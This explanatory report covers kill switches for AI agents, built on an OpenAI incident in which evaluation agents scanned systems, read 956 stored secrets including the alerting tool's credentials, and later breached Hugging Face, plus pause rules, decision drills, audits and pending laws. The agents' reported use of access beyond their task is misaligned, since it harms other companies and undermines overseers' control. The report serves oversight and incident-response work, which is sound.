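On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't say when staff decided to stop the agents, so it's unclear how much of the delay came before that decision. Responders probably spent some of the time working out what to stop, since they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. Carrying out the decision may have been slow too, because OpenAI was still developing company-wide tools for halting evaluations in August.

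### The 30-minute rules

OpenAI then adopted two time limits, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors examine a model's reasoning and actions, and when they flag something concerning, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the monitors identify a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

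The second limit reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under this limit, a highest-severity alert would have led to a pause unless staff could show that nothing was wrong, which would have been hard because the scanning was real.

Both limits are only goals, and the first 30 minutes start when the monitors flag the activity. A pause could therefore come an hour after the activity is flagged, and even longer after it began. That would be far too long for the online shop before Christmas, when its 200 copies could take 72,000 actions in an hour. OpenAI requires this monitoring for training by trial and error and for evaluations when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra model, it requires the monitoring for all use with tools.

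In the August report, OpenAI also promised severity triggers, which list the behaviours that staff must escalate and the response to each. Examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The same protocol is meant to settle who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. OpenAI was still working on both parts in August, and the report doesn't identify who will make these decisions.

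OpenAI says its new monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the team would still have had to decide to stop the agent. An alert reached responders two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue. The rule of pausing by default is therefore at least as important as the better monitors.

### Automatic shutdown and rehearsal since August

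OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web (2026) pointed out that people still made the decision at that stage. In August, OpenAI had said it was working on a way to stop evaluations if the people it paged did not respond quickly.

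By November OpenAI had a much faster switch. The company's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects all the work its models do on research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room goes down, model output stops as well. At least one kind of stop no longer requires a person to decide. The 日本時事新聞 news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), in Japanese, reports that OpenAI automatically halts training work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

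For alerts that still go to people, the faster switch makes the human decision a larger share of the delay. If the teams take their full 30 minutes to decide and the switch then takes 35 seconds, the decision accounts for 98% of the time between the page and the stop.

OpenAI has said much less about rehearsing that decision. Its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, made one team responsible for "safety drills". OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests of the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Such tests can show whether an alarm goes off, but not whether an engineer who can't explain the alarm will pause an expensive run after 30 minutes. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the results of any exercise in which staff practised making that decision.

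Written procedures alone give little reassurance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, already had sections on detecting, triaging and responding to critical safety incidents.

### Why people hesitate

An engineer who isn't sure they are allowed to stop a system will look for someone with the authority to do it. Knight Capital's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The people with that authority may also lack the relevant facts, as at OpenAI in July, when the leaders of the response did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May.

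The downside of stopping an agent is also easier to see than the downside of letting it run. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it describes "great cost and delays" from its new security work. Everyone involved can see those delays, but if an early stop prevents a breach, nobody sees the breach, so the stop looks like a waste of time.

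Blame makes engineers more reluctant to stop an agent. An engineer who stops one needlessly is blamed personally, while harm from waiting is usually blamed on the agent or the company. Waiting can therefore be sensible for the engineer even when it is bad for their employer.

The evidence is usually ambiguous when stopping an agent would do the most good. By the time responders are certain, much of the harm has already happened, so a rule to stop the agent only when sure will nearly always lead staff to stop it late.

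### Comparing the cost of stopping and waiting

Suppose a customer of the shop reports an email that shows someone else's address. The operator needs half an hour to find out whether the agent is leaking addresses, and can either stop the agent or leave it running during the investigation.

Stopping all 40 copies for half an hour affects about 120 conversations. If each costs the shop £5 in staff time and goodwill, the stop costs £600, whether or not the alarm is real. If the agent really is leaking addresses, suppose it sends one bad email a minute and each costs £600 in compensation, staff time and legal advice. Waiting half an hour then costs £18,000. With p as the chance that the alarm is real, the operator should stop first if:

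```
p × £18,000 > £600
```

The two sides are equal when p is one in 30, or about 3.3%. A less harmful fault has a much higher break-even point. In the shop's earlier drill, the agent paid three false refunds every two minutes. At £45 each, those refunds would total £2,025 over half an hour of waiting, so stopping first is worthwhile only if the alarm is at least 30% likely to be real.

| Chance that the alarm is real | Cost of stopping first | Expected cost of waiting, leaked addresses | Expected cost of waiting, wrong refunds |
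|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £600 | £180 | £20 |
| 5% | £600 | £900 | £101 |
| 10% | £600 | £1,800 | £203 |
| 30% | £600 | £5,400 | £608 |

A quick check can be better than either choice. If five minutes is enough to expose a false alarm reliably, checking first costs at most £3,000 in bad emails, and only if the alarm is real. The operator should then check first when the chance that the alarm is real is below about 17%, and stop the agent first when it is higher. The check needs a deadline. A false alarm would normally be cleared within five minutes, so an alarm that is still unexplained by then is more likely to be real than it was at the start.

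A narrower stop can be better still. If the operator turns off only `email_tool_enabled`, the agent can still answer questions and issue refunds. If this stop costs £60 instead of £600, it is worth using without any check when the chance of a real leak is above about 2%. If staff are reluctant to stop the agent, building and testing a cheaper stop might do more good than telling them to be braver.

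The comparison is harder for OpenAI because its losses are mostly unknown. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts told Fortune the computing power used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If pausing ExploitGym for a day in June had cost $100,000, which is a made-up figure, a 2.5% chance of avoiding a $4 million loss would have justified it. That 2.5% has to be the chance that the pause prevents the breach, which is lower than the chance that the alarm is real, because a pause followed by a hasty restart may prevent nothing.

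The $4 million also covers only computing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident. Hugging Face had its own losses, and a company that ignores losses to others will wait too long to stop an agent.

### The case against stopping early

Needless stops are costly, and a low threshold produces many of them. Suppose the shop gets one alarm a week about leaked addresses, and 5% of the alarms are real. Stopping every time costs £31,200 a year, and about 49 of the 52 stops are needless. Waiting every time costs £46,800, which is £15,600 more.

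That saving depends on staff continuing to take the alarms seriously, and after months of false ones they may assume the next is false too. If they respond half an hour late to one real alarm in three, the extra harm is £15,600, which cancels the whole saving. Knight's staff generally didn't read the emails that could have warned them. Anyone who learns what triggers a stop could also shut down the shop's agent with a few invented complaints.

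This argues strongly against stopping for every odd reading, but only weakly against stopping for severe alarms. OpenAI reserves its pause rule for likely violations of critical security boundaries, which should keep needless pauses fairly rare. The shop can limit its rule in the same way and also improve its detector. If a better detector halved the false alarms without missing any real ones, the chance that an alarm is real would rise from 5% to about 9.5%, and stopping first would save about £30,500 a year instead of £15,600.

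### A threshold the team agrees in advance

Nobody can tell a 3% chance from a 6% chance during an emergency, so the team should do the arithmetic beforehand and turn the result into signs an operator can observe. IANS recommends defining when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident, and its list includes unauthorised access, scanning and attempts to bypass controls. By that standard, the scanning at OpenAI on 27 June could have counted as an incident without anyone judging how serious it was.

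The shop's version could fit on one card:

| What staff observe | What they do | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses an account or system outside its job | Stop every copy, then investigate | Anyone on call |
| Two customers in a day report seeing someone else's details | Turn off email, then investigate | Anyone on call |
| One customer reports this | Check for five minutes, then turn off email unless the report is clearly wrong | On-call engineer or deputy |
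| Refunds run at three times the usual rate | Investigate for up to 30 minutes, then stop refunds unless there is a harmless explanation | On-call engineer or deputy |
| The team wants to restart | Name the cause, test the fix, and ask other teams what they have seen | Head of payments or deputy |

More people are allowed to stop the agent than to restart it, because a needless stop usually costs the shop a few hundred pounds, while restarting it before the fault is fixed can cost far more.

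### Drills that train the decision

A decision drill needs no live agent, so the shop can run the drill around a table in 20 minutes. The organiser gives one person the evidence a piece at a time and records when that person decides and why.

The evidence in the exercise should be ambiguous. In one version, a customer complains that an email showed the wrong address, but it might be the customer's old address. Two minutes later, a colleague reports that five recent emails look fine. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if one email in four were wrong, a sample of five would contain no bad ones 24% of the time. A second complaint has been in the support team's inbox since yesterday, but the organiser reveals it only if someone asks. This recreates the gap at OpenAI between the team that saw the signs in May and the leaders of the July response.

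The alarm should be false in about half of the drills. If the fault is always real, staff soon learn that "stop" is the right answer and no longer have to weigh the evidence.

A deputy should be in charge, with the usual decision-maker out of reach. Just before the five minutes are up, the organiser can phone, posing as a sales manager, and ask the deputy to leave email on until a promotion has gone out. The deputy has to know that the card's instructions override the caller's request. If the deputy says "I'd want to check with someone first", the team has found a problem with its decision rights that testing the switch would not reveal.

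After the drill, the team judges the decision by what the deputy knew at the time. Turning off email after the second complaint was a good decision even if both customers were mistaken, and a deputy who left it on without asking anyone did badly even if the agent was fine. Nobody should be blamed for a false alarm that met the threshold, in a drill or a real emergency. With a break-even point of one in 30, 29 out of 30 stops made exactly at that point turn out to be needless. If the shop's staff go a year without a needless stop, they are probably waiting too long.

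The team should also practise the decision to restart. The organiser tells the deputy that engineers have found and fixed a fault, and that customers are waiting. The fix is real, but a second fault remains, and the only sign of it is a complaint that the first fault couldn't have caused. This scenario resembles OpenAI's position on 7 July.

OpenAI handled another restart more cautiously. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it turned those failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sessions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* later argued for requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any of its most advanced trial-and-error training runs.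 The shop needs only a short version of this documentation, such as a page stating the cause, the evidence for the fix and what would make the team stop the agent again.

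## Judging whether a switch has been tested: records, audits and law

An auditor, a new manager or a large customer usually has to judge a kill switch from documents, because they weren't at the drill. If the online shop tells them it has "a tested kill switch", it could be making any of three claims:

- **The switch exists.** The code, the settings page and the runbook are enough to show this.
- **It worked once.** This takes a dated record of a test, with evidence from outside the agent's own software.
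- **It works now, on the system running today.** No document can fully prove this, because every test is in the past.

An operator needs the switch to work when an agent misbehaves, and a past test can't guarantee that. An auditor can at least check how much has changed since the last test by comparing the recorded software versions, tools, credentials and on-call rota with the current ones. If the harness is the same but three new engineers have joined the rota, the auditor can start by asking about their access.

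### Knight Capital's reviews

Staff at Knight Capital reviewed its trading controls several times in the year before the August 2012 losses. The compliance department ran the first review before the market access rule took effect in July 2011, and concluded that Knight met the rule. According to the SEC, that review mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked as intended.

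So Knight did more than check that its controls existed, but it still missed the main problem, which was that the order router had no control that could halt it. Listing and testing the existing controls couldn't reveal a missing one. To find it, the reviewers would have had to start from the ways the router could go wrong and ask what would stop each one.

Knight hadn't documented its first review well enough for later reviewers to see what it had missed. The company's written description of its systems was also incomplete. A September 2011 version left out a trading group that produced a large share of Knight's orders. Knight didn't add its Lead Market Making desk to the description until July 2012, nine months after that desk lost nearly $7.5 million on leftover test data. Staff had to spend considerable time correcting the description before they could evaluate any controls.

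Knight also wrote procedures for regular reviews, but its staff disagreed about whether some of them required evaluating the controls or only confirming that controls existed. The procedure meant to cover evaluation left out controls against duplicate orders and orders that exceeded a firm-wide capital limit. Either kind of control might have limited the losses on 1 August.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate. The rule required a statement that Knight's controls and procedures complied with it, but the certificate said only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, which was more accurate. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive hadn't noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report with a similar error, and all believed that Knight complied.

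An AI company can make the same mistake. It can truthfully say "We have a process for testing the kill switch" even if it has never used the switch.

### A switch, or a tested switch?

Some laws require companies to have a way to stop their systems, but fewer require them to test it.

| Rule | Requires a kill switch? | Requires a test of it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC market access rule, for US brokers | Not by name | A yearly review of how effective the controls are, with the method left to the firm | In force |
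| EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, for algorithmic trading | Yes | Yes, yearly | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, for high-risk AI | Yes, where appropriate | Before sale, under Article 9, but no regular drill | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, for the largest US AI companies | Yes | No | In committee |

The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year, but it doesn't mention a kill switch. The SEC nevertheless faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt its router. WilmerHale said that this finding and several others resembled requirements in another regulation that the SEC had only proposed at the time. A compliance officer who read the market access rule carefully in 2011 could have missed that the router needed a kill switch.

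The EU's trading regulation is the most demanding of the four. Article 12 requires "kill functionality", which it defines as the ability to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. Article 10 requires firms to test every year that this and other controls can cope with heavy trading, including twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months. Article 14 requires a yearly test of the firm's business continuity arrangements, which include a policy for using the kill functionality and arrangements for shutting down a trading algorithm.

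The regulation still leaves gaps. Cancelling unexecuted orders would have done little for Knight, because its router kept sending new orders that traded almost at once. A firm in that position would also need the shutdown arrangements. The heavy-trading tests must not affect the live system, so they can miss faults in live accounts and settings. A hidden failure could also go unnoticed for a year, which is a long time.

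Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Where appropriate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against the Act's requirements before selling it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but none of these articles requires those people to practise using the stop button. An auditor who relied on the Act alone might therefore learn only that the button worked on the provider's version of the system before the sale.

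EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since the dates have already changed once, a company should check them in the current text of the Act. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it on either date.

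### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require large AI companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The draft dated 13 July does not require anyone to test that capability. The department would verify a shutdown only after ordering one, and it could order one only after a serious incident, so for some companies the first outside check of the switch would come during an emergency.

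Another weakness of the bill is its exception for violations caused by a technical defect, which don't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This sensibly protects a company that tests its switch, finds a fault and repairs it. But the 30 days start at discovery, so a company that never tests has no known defect to correct. Read literally, the clause might even excuse a company whose switch failed during a government-ordered shutdown, as long as it repaired the switch within 30 days, though a court might well read the clause more narrowly.

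Supporters could fairly reply that a company isn't "maintaining" a capability that has stopped working, and that the department could write testing into its rules. The bill also directs the department to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, which could include a test schedule. As drafted, though, the bill leaves testing to the department, which hasn't yet written the rules or the standards.

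Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported at the end of November that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu, its sponsor, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it will have to be reintroduced. The bill would cover only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in one of OpenAI's tests.

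*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two later bills with related ideas, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, the US standards agency NIST would develop standards and best practices for controlling AI agents. Those standards would be a natural place for a testing requirement.

### Who decides, and how it would be done

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, examines cutting off electricity as a last resort for stopping an AI system. It concludes that current US policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. It finds that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power both quickly and legally, and that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when their grid connection failed.

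The paper deliberately leaves out controls on the model itself, so it doesn't assess the kind of switch the shop uses. Its criticism also only partly fits the AI Kill Switch Act, which lists technical actions that a company must be able to take. The criticism does apply to deadlines and rehearsals, because the bill gives no deadline for carrying out an order beyond "as soon as practicable" and doesn't require the company or the department to rehearse one.

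The paper sets out six steps for stopping an AI system, from monitoring to cutting the power, and gives a reason why each might fail. One that matters a great deal for an ordinary drill is that withdrawing an agent's credentials fails if the agent holds some that nobody knows about. The shop's pass checklist includes trying the agent's credentials on each service, but a tester can only try credentials on the shop's list. It is better to ask the payment company for every active key on the account and compare those keys with the shop's list.

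### The audits agreed with the White House

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
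3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The auditor therefore has to judge whether controls work, which is the right question, but the audit covers a kill switch only if it counts as one of those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls must monitor models "around critical areas" and ensure they don't access systems in unexpected ways. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), in Chinese, reports that the government and the companies haven't fully defined those areas, and none of these accounts mentions shutdown.

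The audits may cover shutdown controls, but nothing published so far requires them to. A company could list its kill switch among its controls, and the auditor would then have to assess it. If the company left it out, an auditor who worked only from the company's list would repeat the mistake of Knight's first review.

The timetable is also loose. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have voluntarily pledged to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

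Knight's settlement with the SEC was much stricter. Knight had to pay for an independent consultant to whom SEC staff had no objection, and give that consultant access to its files and personnel. The review had to cover Knight's procedures for responding to incidents. Within 30 days of starting, the consultant had to propose a deadline for the report, subject to the SEC's approval. The finished report had to go to Knight and the SEC at the same time, and Knight then had 30 days to say when it would adopt the recommendations. The SEC had far more power over Knight than the White House has over companies that volunteer, but those companies could put similar terms in their auditors' contracts.

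Some evaluators may have enough access to test a switch. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access", and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Evaluators with such access could watch a shutdown drill in person. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment. Withdrawing an agent's permissions would fall under security controls and permissions, but naming shutdown explicitly would be safer.

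The evaluators' independence matters too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, argues that evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. At Knight, a senior member of the business unit under review had to approve each regular review. That person can correct factual errors but also has a reason to prefer a short list of problems.

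### A one-page drill record

A good drill record lets someone who wasn't there tell what the drill tested and what it left out. The shop's record could fit on one page. In this example, the agent recently gained a tool for issuing store credit, and the drill fails on one item.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Harness 4.17 on all ten workers, refund tool 2.9, store credit tool 1.0 |
| Scope | `refund_agent_enabled` on all 40 live copies, the overnight queue and the payment key. Not tested: refunds split across two cards |
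| Date | Wednesday 4 November 2026, 10:31 to 11:20. Staff knew the week but not the day |
| Operator | Second on-call engineer, using their own login, first time in this role |
| Timings (predictions in brackets) | Alert 200 s (240), decision 320 s (360), using the switch 25 s (30), propagation 56 s (60) |
| Late effects | **One.** A customer received £20 of store credit at 10:41:38, 37 seconds after the reported stop |
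| Faults | The store credit tool doesn't check for a stop before it issues credit |
| Repairs | Agent team added the check in store credit tool 1.1, released 6 November |
| Retest | 9 November: operator stopped one live copy during a store credit call, and no credit followed |
| Result | Fail. Next full shutdown test due by 4 February 2027 |

This test shouldn't count as a pass, even though £20 is trivial and all four timings were faster than predicted. The amount depended on what the agent happened to be doing when the operator stopped it. In a real emergency, with forty copies wrongly issuing credit, the same fault could let through forty payments after the stop. Revoking the payment key wouldn't block them, because store credit comes from the shop's own order system.

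The result should stay "fail" after the repair. If someone changes it to "pass" once the retest succeeds, a later reader will think the whole shutdown worked on 4 November. The shop has never passed a full test with version 1.1 of the store credit tool. Its evidence for the repaired version is that one copy stopped, plus whatever its automated tests cover.

The repair may also be too narrow, as Knight's was after its test-data loss. The shop should find out whether any of the agent's other tools also act without checking for a stop, and add the findings to the record.

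An auditor can check the page against records that other companies keep, which are difficult to fake. The payment company's records should include refunds just before 10:41 and none afterwards. The settings service's log should show that the second engineer's account, not an administrator's, changed the flag. Checking two or three entries this way takes less than an hour.

### Signs of a test done for show

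Companies have reasons to choose an easy test. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that shutting down a system has competitive and operational costs, and that companies' incentives discourage them from using even a simple switch. A thorough drill has some of the same costs and may also produce a written record of failure.

None of the signs below proves that a test was for show, since each can have an innocent explanation.

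| What the auditor notices | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No drill has ever found a fault | The switch is simple and rarely changes | A drill with a planted fault |
| The engineer who built the switch always operates it | The team is very small | A drill led by the least experienced person on the rota |
| The agent was idle when the operator stopped it | The team wanted to spare customers | A stop during a refund |
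| The only evidence is a picture of the dashboard | Nobody thought to save more | The payment company's records for the same hour |
| Every drill takes place just before the yearly audit | The audit reminds people to do it | Results of tests after the latest releases |
| Staff closed a fault without a retest | The repair only corrected a phone number | A call to that number |

A run of passes proves little by itself, so a planted fault is used to check that the drill can detect a broken switch. In the test environment, someone removes the line of code that makes the refund tool check for a stop. The team then runs its usual drill without knowing about the change. If the drill still passes, it can't detect that fault, and its earlier passes are much weaker evidence that the switch works.

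An auditor can also ask for a demonstration on the spot. The auditor picks one live copy of the agent and one of its tools, and the engineer on duty stops that copy while the tool is running. This takes about ten minutes and interrupts one customer's conversation. It covers only a small part of the shutdown, but it tests the current software and login, and whoever is on call.
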